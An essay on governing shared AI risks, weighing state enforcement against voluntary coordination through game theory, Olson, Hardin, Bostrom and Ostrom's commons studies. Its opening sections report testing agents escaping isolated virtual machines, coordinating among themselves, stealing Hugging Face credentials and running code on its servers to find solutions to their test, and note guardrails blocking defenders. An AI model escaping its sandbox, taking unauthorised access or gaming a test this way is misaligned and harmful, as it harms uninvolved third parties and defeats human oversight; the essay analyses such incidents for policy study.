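# Does governing shared AI risks need a capable state, or can coordination do the work?

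## Shared AI risks and the problem of acting together

Some risks from artificial intelligence affect people everywhere, but the work of reducing them falls to a few companies and governments. Social scientists call this a collective-action problem, in which a group would gain from acting together, but each member gains more by leaving the effort to others, or acts only if sure that others will. One side of an old dispute holds that only a state able to compel people can solve such problems. The other holds that coordination, meaning agreement and mutual adjustment among parties whom no authority compels, is often enough. For AI, the dispute is mostly about frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level, and the governments that might oversee them.

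An incident in July 2026 shows the problem on a small scale. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, programs that take many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. They had reduced safeguards and ran inside isolated virtual machines meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got onto the internet, passed messages to one another through shared software, and searched other companies' systems for solutions to their test. One of those companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. The agents took credentials there and ran their own code on dozens of servers.

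To clean up after the attack, Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to change their access tokens. When its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, the company still did not know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack on 20 July and announced it the next day. The damage was modest. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that the customer content the agents reached was limited to five datasets.

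Whether this was one company's failure or the industry's is already a matter for the courts. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Both could be right, since OpenAI may have been careless, and the public would still be exposed to other labs' tests even if OpenAI's were safe. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that other companies, including his own, had had similar though less severe incidents. He argued that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had been its own. He granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage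 was minimal, but he worries that a more capable swarm, 6 to 12 months on, could do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a guess by someone who has a commercial stake in how governments treat his rivals, but who also sees the systems up close.

### Which AI risks are shared

Hugging Face bore what economists call an externality. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes externalities as uncompensated costs that fall on third parties and that market prices do not reflect. It lists many possible AI externalities, including lost privacy, discrimination, displaced workers, and the water and energy that data centres consume. In the dispute about states and coordination, a risk is shared when people cannot escape it through their own precautions or their own country's laws, because it depends on what developers elsewhere do. Most of the externalities on the list are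 not shared in this sense. If employers use a biased hiring program, their own government can forbid it, whatever other governments do, and a town can refuse a data centre that would drain its river.

Loss of control and misuse both pass this test. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's direction and nobody can readily stop them. The July agents, which crossed from one company's network into another's, were a mild case. Misuse means that a person uses a model to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A country that bans a model that can be misused this way gains little protection if a developer abroad releases it. The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Agents have carried out real cyberattacks that no human ordered, but a pandemic created with AI help and a catastrophic loss of control remain forecasts.

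Racing also belongs on the list. A developer that cuts short its safety testing to release first has not yet hurt anybody, but it has made the other two harms more likely and put pressure on its competitors to do the same. Race dynamics and collective-action problems usually occur together in practice, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes them: competition reduces safety directly, whereas a collective-action problem can block a safety measure that everybody agrees would be beneficial, because each party free-rides (enjoys the shared benefit without contributing to it) or cannot make a credible promise.

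Some risks are partly national and partly shared. A government can reduce the harm automation does to its own workers, but its firms still compete with foreign firms that automate. Non-consensual intimate imagery has an identifiable victim, and a national law can reach many of the culprits, though the tools cross borders easily. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses such imagery to illustrate a market failure, and says that companies have the least incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The July attack was an easy case by that standard, because there was one victim, with security staff and logs, and the culprit came forward within a week of the victim's disclosure.

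### Public goods and common-pool resources

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether anyone can keep non-payers out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives international examples of all four combinations.

| | Non-payers can be shut out | Non-payers cannot be shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Use leaves less for others | Private good: an oil reserve | Common-pool resource: ocean fish stocks |
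| Use leaves as much for others | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate, a low risk of world war |

A low risk of AI catastrophe is a public good. If developers make a runaway system less likely, everyone is safer, including people who contributed nothing, and one person's safety doesn't reduce another's. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little of this safety because a company bears the full cost of its safety work but gets only a small part of the benefit. Both companies and countries can free-ride on the safety work of others.

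Safety research fits the public-good model less well. A method for testing models is a public good once published, but a company can instead keep it secret, which makes it a club good. Some safety methods also make models more capable, so sharing them spreads the abilities that worry people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by identifying "areas of mutual interest", where competing developers can share work with minimal downside.

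Common-pool resources are rarer in AI than the frequent talk of an "AI commons" suggests. The clearest example is public trust. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, after which the whole industry loses the public's confidence and enters a slump. Each developer draws on that trust when it takes a risk, and none can reserve a share for itself. One could also treat the total danger the world will tolerate as a stock that every reckless release depletes.

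Past that point the comparison weakens. Fishers who overfish see their catches shrink, and the stock may recover if they stop, while an AI catastrophe may come without warning or leave no second chance. Fishers also depend on the fishery they are ruining, so the people who make the rules are largely the people who would suffer, whereas most people exposed to AI risk have no say in any developer's decisions. The inputs to AI also differ from a fishery. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that copying a dataset or a model costs nothing while producing one remains expensive, which makes free riding worse. Computing power, by contrast, is concentrated in few hands and easy to withhold, which makes it the easiest layer of AI to govern. These differences matter for anyone who wants to apply Elinor Ostrom's findings about communities that looked after shared fisheries and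 pastures to AI.

### Two games

Public goods differ in how hard they are to supply, depending on what each party would do if it knew what the others were doing. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) distinguishes between situations where individual and collective interests diverge and situations where they converge. Two standard games make this difference precise.

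Suppose two developers, A and B, are each deciding whether to do thorough safety work. A developer who does the work gives up 4 units, and the resulting reduction in shared risk is worth 3 units to A and 3 to B. Each developer's work therefore brings the pair 6 units in exchange for 4, so the pair gains if both do it. In each cell below, A's result comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B takes care | B cuts corners |
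|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A cuts corners | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B takes care, A gets 2 by taking care and 3 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets −1 by taking care and 0 by cutting corners. Either way, A gains 1 unit by cutting corners. B faces the same payoffs, so both cut corners and get 0 when each could have had 2. Better information does not help, because A would gain by cutting corners even if it were certain that B would take care. The payoffs have to change, and any penalty above 1 unit for cutting corners is enough.

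*The Tragedy of Productivity (2025)* examines why commitments to safety coexist with accelerating development. One possible explanation, shown in the table, is that a developer can sincerely prefer that everybody take care and still have reason to cut corners.

Now suppose that safety work helps only if both developers do it. This might be true of safeguards against misuse, since an attacker blocked by one model can try the other. The work is worth 6 to each developer if both do it and nothing if only one does.

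| Assurance game | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 2, 2 | −4, 0 |
| A cuts corners | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

If B takes care, A does better by taking care too, earning 2 instead of 0. If B cuts corners, A loses 4 by taking care. It is therefore stable for both to take care or for both to cut corners, and the developers may get stuck cutting corners even though neither would gain by cheating if both took care. They lack trust, and the table shows how much they need. If A believes that B will take care with probability *p*, then A expects 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) from taking care, which is positive when *p* is above two-thirds. A credible inspection report could raise *p* above that level without any need for fines.

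Which game AI developers are in depends partly on what they believe. If each developer in the first table valued its own safety work at 5 to itself instead of 3, that work would be worth its cost of 4 whatever the other did. The dilemma would disappear, so developers who take catastrophe seriously need less policing. But if the developers in the second table valued joint care at 3 instead of 6, each would lose by it, and they wouldn't bother however much they trusted each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the danger falls on all the players alike, unlike ordinary pollution, which falls on outsiders. That assumption fits human extinction fairly well but fits the July attack badly, since the damage fell on a company that had no part in the test.

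Governments may face a mixture of an assurance problem and a prisoner's dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that countries may have to trade off safety measures against advancing their own AI capabilities, particularly if they think other countries are not adopting comparable measures. That worry about others sounds like an assurance problem. But a country that was sure the others would hold back might still be tempted to pull ahead, in which case it faces a prisoner's dilemma. A literature review, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), finds that papers on racing largely agree that competition undermines safety, and differ mainly on whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

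Both tables leave out the benefit of safety work to the public. Two developers could coordinate perfectly, reach the top left-hand cell, and still do far less safety work than the public would want, because they don't count that benefit when deciding how much to do.

### State capacity

If the payoffs have to change, a state is the obvious candidate to change them, provided it has the capacity. State capacity is a government's practical ability to learn what is happening, make rules and enforce them. It differs from size, because a government can spend half of national income, mostly on pensions and hospitals, and employ nobody who can read the logs of a model's safety test. It also differs from centralisation, since the government suing OpenAI is one state in a federation.

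People most often miss how a state's capability differs from its legal authority. A state can have the authority to bring a case and still depend on the defendant for its facts. California has the authority to sue, and its investigators evidently learned something by asking. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations. But Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also quotes the attorney general as saying that the true extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent.

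A state can also lose the will to cooperate without losing the capacity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that safety cooperation needs commitment over years or decades, and that one administration may negotiate standards that the next abandons.

### Six jobs

Whoever governs a shared risk, whether a ministry, an industry body or a group of companies with a contract, has the same work to do.

1. Set rules. Somebody must decide what developers may and may not do, precisely enough that others can recognise a breach. For the July test OpenAI chose its own safeguards.
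2. Bring in everyone who matters. A rule does little if it leaves out a developer able to cause the harm by itself.
3. Check compliance. This is difficult even from the inside. One team at OpenAI noticed agents using the improvised message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what was going on.
4. Punish breaches. The penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating. California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, that would come to $200,000 apiece, so the order to change OpenAI's practices, which the state also seeks, would matter far more.
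5. Settle disputes. Hugging Face's chief executive is not suing and has asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). If OpenAI refuses, somebody has to decide what it owes.
6. Revise the rules. Safeguards misfire. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their guardrails could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, and its staff had to switch to a model they could run themselves.

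These jobs matter to different degrees in the two games. In an assurance game, clear rules, full membership and reliable checks may be enough, and private parties can plausibly provide all three. In a prisoner's dilemma, whether the arrangement works depends on the fourth job. De Neufville and Baum distinguish government regulation, private markets and community self-organising as ways of solving collective-action problems, and think it unlikely that any one of them can handle the full range of these problems that AI presents.

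## The case for a capable state

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes considered a bargain in which one party must perform first. That party has no assurance that the other will follow, because a promise is too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger. A sensible person therefore refuses to go first, and bargains that would benefit both sides never begin. Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words," and argued for a state with the power to enforce them.

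Hobbes's case for a sovereign holds even if some people would gladly keep their bargains, because they will still hold back for fear that others won't. A sovereign who punishes cheats removes the gain from cheating, which solves a prisoner's dilemma, and gives honest people grounds for trust, which solves an assurance problem. Some AI developers now apply this reasoning to themselves. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive has asked Congress to impose on all his competitors the kind of brake his company applied to itself.

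The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the argument its best-known modern form in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), which pictures a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herdsmen use it, and each extra cow earns its owner 1 unit but destroys 2 units' worth of shared grazing. The owner bears only a tenth of that loss, 0.2, and gains 0.8 overall, while the group as a whole loses 1. Every herdsman makes the same calculation, so they keep adding cows until the pasture fails. Hardin also applied this reasoning to pollution, which is closer to AI risk because people put something harmful into a commons instead of taking something out.

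Hardin distrusted appeals to conscience because they penalise whoever responds to them. His main subject was population growth, and he argued that people who limit their families for the common good leave fewer descendants. The argument is more plausible when applied to companies, since a developer that slows down out of conscience loses customers and staff to developers that don't. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", by which he meant taxes and parking fines as much as prohibitions. He observed that nobody enjoys paying taxes, but people accept compulsory ones because voluntary ones would favour those without a conscience.

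### Olson's arithmetic

Hardin's story was about one kind of resource, but the economist Mancur Olson worked out a general condition in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He asked when any individual would act to further a shared interest. Many social scientists had assumed that people with such an interest would act together.

Suppose a shared benefit is worth *V* to the whole group and costs *C* to provide, and one member receives a share *F* of it. If that member pays the full cost, it gains *FV* − *C*. It therefore acts alone only if *FV* is greater than *C*, which means *F* must be greater than *C*/*V*. The group as a whole gains whenever *V* is greater than *C*, which is a much easier condition to meet.

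A safeguard might cost 10 and be worth 3 to each of six developers. It is worth 18 in all, so the group would gain 8. But a developer that built it alone would pay 10 for a benefit of 3, so no one builds it. The result changes if one developer would gain 12 from the safeguard, perhaps because it has the most customers to lose after an accident. That developer builds it alone and comes out 2 ahead, and the other five gain 3 each without paying. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

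A privileged group still gets too little safety. Safety usually comes in degrees, and each further layer tends to cost more than the last. In the table below, each layer costs more than the one before but is worth the same to a given developer.

| Layer of safeguards | Cost | Bought alone by a developer that values each layer at 3? | Bought alone by a developer that values each layer at 12? | Worth buying for six developers that value each layer at 3 (18 together)? |
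|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 17 | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | 26 | No | No | No |

Six equal developers would do best with four layers, but none would buy more than one alone. If one of the six values each layer at 12, it buys three. Each layer is then worth 27 to the group, so all five are worth having, but the group still stops at three. The five smaller developers contribute nothing, since they already enjoy three layers and the next costs 17, more than it is worth to any of them. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. In "An Economic Theory of Alliances" (1966), he and Richard Zeckhauser found the same pattern in NATO, whose larger members tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

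Cooperation gets harder as a group grows because each member's share of the benefit usually shrinks, organising costs more, and members are less likely to notice who hasn't contributed. Olson divided groups without a privileged member into two classes. In an "intermediate" group, members are few enough to notice one another's behaviour, and they may or may not cooperate. A "latent" group is so large that no one's contribution makes a visible difference, and it does nothing unless somebody adds a selective incentive, which is a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member contributed. American trade unions used compulsory membership, while doctors' associations offered journals and help with malpractice suits only to members. Olson noted that no major modern state has funded itself through voluntary contributions, despite the patriotism it can call on.

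A selective incentive doesn't have to be large. If the six equal developers split the cost of the 10-unit safeguard, each pays about 1.7 for a benefit of 3. A developer that expects the other five to go ahead anyway can save 1.7 by dropping out. It would stay in if not paying meant losing a licence worth more than that. A government that already runs courts and issues licences can add such a condition cheaply.

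However, Olson's theory supports a state less directly than his reputation suggests. There are few frontier developers, and they watch each other closely, so they form an intermediate or even a privileged group, and Olson thought such groups sometimes succeed without compulsion. The public is the latent group. Billions of people have a stake in AI safety, but hardly any would gain enough individually to pay for a model evaluation or a lobbyist. Suppose another safeguard costs 50 and is worth 18 to the developers and 1,000 to everyone else. Even developers who cooperated perfectly would refuse to build it. A state can act on the public's behalf by taxing people to pay for the safeguard or by ordering the developers to build it. On this reading, the case for a state rests more on developers leaving out the public's benefit than on any inability to cooperate.

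### What racing does to safety

Olson's members only decline to contribute, but competitors may also gain by cutting the safety they already have. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

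A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium level of safety among *n* teams with enmity *e* is *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* at 1, two half-hostile teams (*e* = 0.5) take full precautions. Four such teams take half, and four complete enemies (*e* = 1) take a quarter, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. Safety falls because a small cut in it always raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount, however many rivals or however much enmity there is. With more rivals, a team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter, and with more enmity, it has more to lose by coming second.

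Developers usually take less care when they know one another's progress. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. If it took any more care than that, the runner-up would skip enough precautions to overtake it. Two complete enemies who know nothing about capabilities each choose a safety level of one-half. If they know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety averages one-third, because that is the average size of its lead. The lead is small in the real industry, too. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The model's result is a problem for proposals to increase transparency, but it concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, and inspectors could report on a company's precautions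 without revealing how advanced its models are.

In the model, adding a team doesn't always reduce safety. If each team knows only its own capability and enmity is very low, at 0.1, going from two teams to three raises the winner's average safety slightly, from about 0.61 to 0.63. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can take more care and still win. But at an enmity of 0.5, a third team lowers safety from 0.44 to 0.38.

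The model does not include a government, but it shows what one would have to change. Its assumption of one finish line and one prize makes it somewhat pessimistic, and later models relax that assumption. In "The race for an artificial general intelligence" (2020), Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modeled the race as a contest in which everyone must spend resources to compete. They found that the danger depends partly on whether there is a worthwhile second prize, and suggested that governments could use taxes and public procurement to weaken the incentive to win regardless of the consequences.

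"To Regulate or Not" (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, models a race in which the careless developer bears the risk, because a disaster wipes out its own gains. Developers copy whichever strategy has been succeeding. Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If doing so carries less than about a 33% risk of disaster, developers as a group do better by going fast. Above about 78%, caution spreads without regulation. Regulation helps developers only between those figures, where they settle on carelessness even though they would all be better off careful. These thresholds are based only on developers' interests, so they understate the case for intervening where outsiders get hurt. But they show that, even in theory, the danger of racing is not enough to establish the need for a regulator.

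### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom later extended the argument from developers to the whole world. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) makes the most ambitious case for state power in this literature, in roughly these steps:

1. Inventing is like drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.
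2. If research continues, somebody will probably draw a black ball eventually, and nobody can put it back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one so far mainly by luck. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but before anybody understood the physics, nobody could have known that a bomb wouldn't be possible with glass, metal and a battery.
3. The world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition". Governments cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would choose mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.
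4. In that condition, a black ball leads to devastation. If it is cheap to use, a lone attacker will use it. If only powerful states can use it, competition may push them into doing so. Bostrom defines devastation as at least 15% of the world's population dead, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.
5. Nobody can stop all dangerous research or make everyone's motives benign. Protection therefore requires extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

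The argument depends mostly on step 2, and nobody knows how to estimate its probability. Bostrom presents the hypothesis only as plausible. Step 4 also depends on attack staying ahead of defence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. If he is right, a dangerous capability might arrive along with a protection against it.

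The most serious objection is that the powers needed to prevent a catastrophe could also make tyranny possible. Bostrom illustrates what preventive policing might require with a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones whose output computers screen for signs of a forbidden weapon. A government with such a system could suppress any opposition, and if it ruled the whole world, no foreign power could help overthrow it. The economist Bryan Caplan had already warned, in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), that fear of other catastrophes might lead people to accept a world government that never ends. Bostrom acknowledges the danger and stops short of recommending the tag, but he argues that a very great risk could justify measures that would otherwise be intolerable. Deciding whether it does means weighing that risk against the risk of permanent tyranny, and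 estimates of both are poor.

Governing frontier AI requires much less surveillance than this for now, because training a leading model takes large data centres, which a government can inspect without watching anyone's home. Under this argument, the state would need more intrusive surveillance if dangerous models became cheap enough for individuals to train.

### What current advocates propose

In June 2026, Amodei proposed something like aviation safety law in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Outside assessors would test large models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block the release of a model that failed. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing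 operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

By November he wanted government authority to begin earlier in a model's life. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles he would put into American law:

1. Developers assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They publish serious incidents.
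2. A government agency, or private assessors it has approved, tests and audits the models. If a model poses unacceptable risks, the authorities can block its release, its internal use or its training, under a clear procedure.
3. Independent evaluators get employee-like access to each developer.
4. After training a model that is much more capable than its predecessors, a developer waits about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The agency can extend the wait.
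5. Safety and security standards rise with capability. If a model reaches a given level without meeting the standard for it, the authorities can stop its training or deployment.

The extension from release to training and internal use matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test, which a power to block releases would not have covered. The waiting period targets what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. It is also a fairly direct solution to a race between companies, since they keep their relative positions if they all wait, whereas a company that waits alone gives up most of its lead.

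UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Amodei considered a cap on the computing power that companies devote to new capabilities, but prefers thresholds that an agency would set. He wants a law because it is not enough for most companies to behave well. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports his comparison with aviation and medicines, where one company that breaks the rules can endanger the public. He would also let states pass stricter laws than Congress does, and keep developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

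Several critics think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams, says nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of it but doubts that the reports and audits will be effective, since a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but gives the regulator little information.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in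 prison. Companies would face what the bill calls the corporate death penalty, which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The United States would also have to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, alliances and export controls.

The bill's penalty is a very plain form of Hobbes's sword, since it exceeds almost any gain from cheating. But a penalty also needs a clear offence, and the sponsors' definition of superintelligence has shifted. Their summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their release on introducing the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The difference could decide whether products already on sale would be illegal. Axios'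 *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level ability across all kinds of tasks.

In September, the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The November elections will change who controls Congress, but President Trump, who has resisted federal oversight of AI, remains in office.

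Amodei says that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build it first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Only the first is a collective-action argument, and an enforceable worldwide ban would address it. The other two would still apply even if every country agreed to stop. So he and the bill's sponsors disagree about how dangerous the technology is as well as how much a state can enforce.

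In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf objects to letting companies design the enforcement. He was responding to Amodei's September essay, which offered embedded evaluators as a voluntary commitment and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Karpf points out that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it. He expects evaluators whom a developer invites in to resemble Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron before its fraud came to light, because they will either be paid well by the developer's backers and depend on the people they assess, or earn a fraction of what the engineers around them earn and soon apply for jobs there.

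Amodei's November plan would solve part of this problem by making the evaluators compulsory. The problem of pay remains, but it has a known remedy. American national banks pay fees that fund their federal examiners, and a bank cannot stop paying because it dislikes an examiner's findings.

### Managed pastures and real governments

Critics of Hardin's article have long complained that his pasture was not a commons in the historical sense. English villagers who shared grazing land often limited how many animals each household could keep, and fined those who exceeded the limit. In 1975, Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop distinguished open access, where nobody can exclude anybody, from common property, which belongs to a group that can exclude outsiders and make rules for its members. Hardin had described open access, and in a 1998 article in *Science* he conceded that his biggest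 mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". Elinor Ostrom's field studies documented many groups that managed shared resources for generations without a central authority to force them.

This objection refutes the claim that sharing alone leads to ruin, but not Hardin's point that somebody must be able to impose limits, since the villages also fined people. He called this mutual coercion, and a group can coerce its own members without a government ministry. But the villagers were protecting themselves, because households that overgrazed a common went hungry. Their example gives AI developers no reason to protect outsiders.

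The other weakness is the step from needing compulsion to trusting a particular government with it. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized a "nirvana" approach to policy, which compares real markets with an ideal government. Adding a penalty of the right size to the tables above, and assuming it falls on the right company, makes the same comparison. A real regulator has to find the breach first. Amodei himself raised the problem in June, citing Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need. The researchers Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, whom Common Dreams also quotes, think that approving models case by case will fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might later do. Official approval could then make dangerous work look respectable.

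Governments also have motives of their own. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and that most states fear driving innovation elsewhere. Companies may capture the agencies that oversee them, and politicians with the power to block models may use it against companies they dislike. Amodei's June proposal tries to limit that last danger by confining the power to his four risks and adding protections against political favouritism.

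Hardin admitted that administrators are corruptible and that somebody has to keep them honest, but he thought people too readily reject a flawed reform without asking whether the status quo is worse. This argument is fair when the alternative is an unmanaged pasture, but it doesn't answer someone who proposes a different form of management.

Hobbes described sovereigns as facing one another like gladiators, with weapons drawn and no power above them. He could tolerate this because each ruler still kept order at home and let his subjects prosper. But order at home is not enough to protect people from a risk that crosses borders. Internationally, then, an advocate of compulsion must either accept an authority above governments, with the dangers Bostrom describes, or rely on agreements that nobody can force governments to keep.

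## The case for self-governance by the parties involved

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying agreements that no outside power enforced. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she accepted that the tragedy of the commons and the prisoner's dilemma describe real traps, but she objected to the policy advice that people drew from them. In the opening chapter, "Reflections on the Commons", she pointed out that the prisoners cannot change the rules because they are in jail, whereas people who share a pasture can often meet, bargain and write new ones. Some groups manage this and others destroy what they depend on, and she wanted to know why.

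Anthropologists, historians, foresters and others had already described many shared fisheries, forests and canals, but few read work from outside their own field. At Indiana University, Ostrom's colleagues compiled a bibliography of nearly 1,000 cases, which later grew to nearly 5,000. Her team kept those based on long fieldwork that recorded the resource, its users, their rules and the results. She then compared arrangements that had lasted for centuries with others that had failed. The book's second chapter, *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance in CPR* (her abbreviation for a common-pool resource), explains that she chose small resources because self-organisation is easier to observe there. It also limits the analysis to cases where users have no power over the market for what they produce and their actions have little effect on people who live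 beyond the resource.

### Valencia's canals and Bodrum's fishery

Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, share the water of a river that some years floods and other years nearly dries up. In 1435, 84 of them met in a monastery to approve written rules for two canals, and some of those rules were already centuries old. In an ordinary dry season, water passed along each canal from the first farm to the last. When it reached a farmer, he could take as much as his crops needed, provided he wasted none. If he wasn't ready, he waited for the next round. In a severe drought, the farms with the neediest crops went first.

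This made cheating easy to spot. A farmer whose turn was ending could see the next farmer waiting at his gate, and the farmers paid guards to patrol the canals. They also elected an officer to run each canal, and he had to farm land on it himself. Every Thursday the officers of seven canals held a court outside the cathedral. They heard cases without lawyers, in front of many onlookers, and ruled on the spot.

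Records of fines from 1443 and 1486 survive for Castellón, a Spanish district with a similar system. About 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to take water out of turn. The records show roughly 200 such thefts a year, or 0.8% of the 25,000 chances, and the usual fine was a few pennies. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even four times as many would put the rate at only about 3%.

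Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, had a successful inshore fishery until the 1970s. The government then encouraged some fishers to build trawlers, and rarely enforced the rule keeping trawlers three miles offshore. The first trawlers did well, which drew in more boats, until the fleet as a whole spent more on fishing than it earned. The total catch stayed about the same, so fishers had to work harder for their share. By 1983 some 400 fishers were competing with one another and with sport fishermen, spear-fishermen and charter boats, and a cooperative that had tried to mediate had disappeared. Any limit on boats or nets would have hurt some of these groups more than others, and they had no forum where they could easily trade concessions.

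Alanya, about 400 kilometres to the east and under the same national law, had also seen violence among its fishers. Members of the local cooperative listed the usable fishing spots, and every September all the licensed fishers drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. A fisher with a good spot was certain to turn up and would catch anyone who had taken it. The system took more than a decade of trial and error to work out. Alanya had only about 100 fishers, many of them in small boats, so they had less to reconcile than Bodrum's fishers did. Ostrom doesn't blame Bodrum's failure on any single cause.

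### Eight design principles

The long-lived systems had few specific rules in common, but they shared more general features, which Ostrom set out as eight design principles. She called these principles speculative. Each guards against a particular way cooperation can break down.

1. Boundaries are clear: people know who may use the resource and where it ends. Otherwise outsiders take whatever the members save, and the members stop saving.
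2. Rules fit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more. A rule designed for one valley may starve the crops in the next, and people who pay for other people's water eventually refuse.
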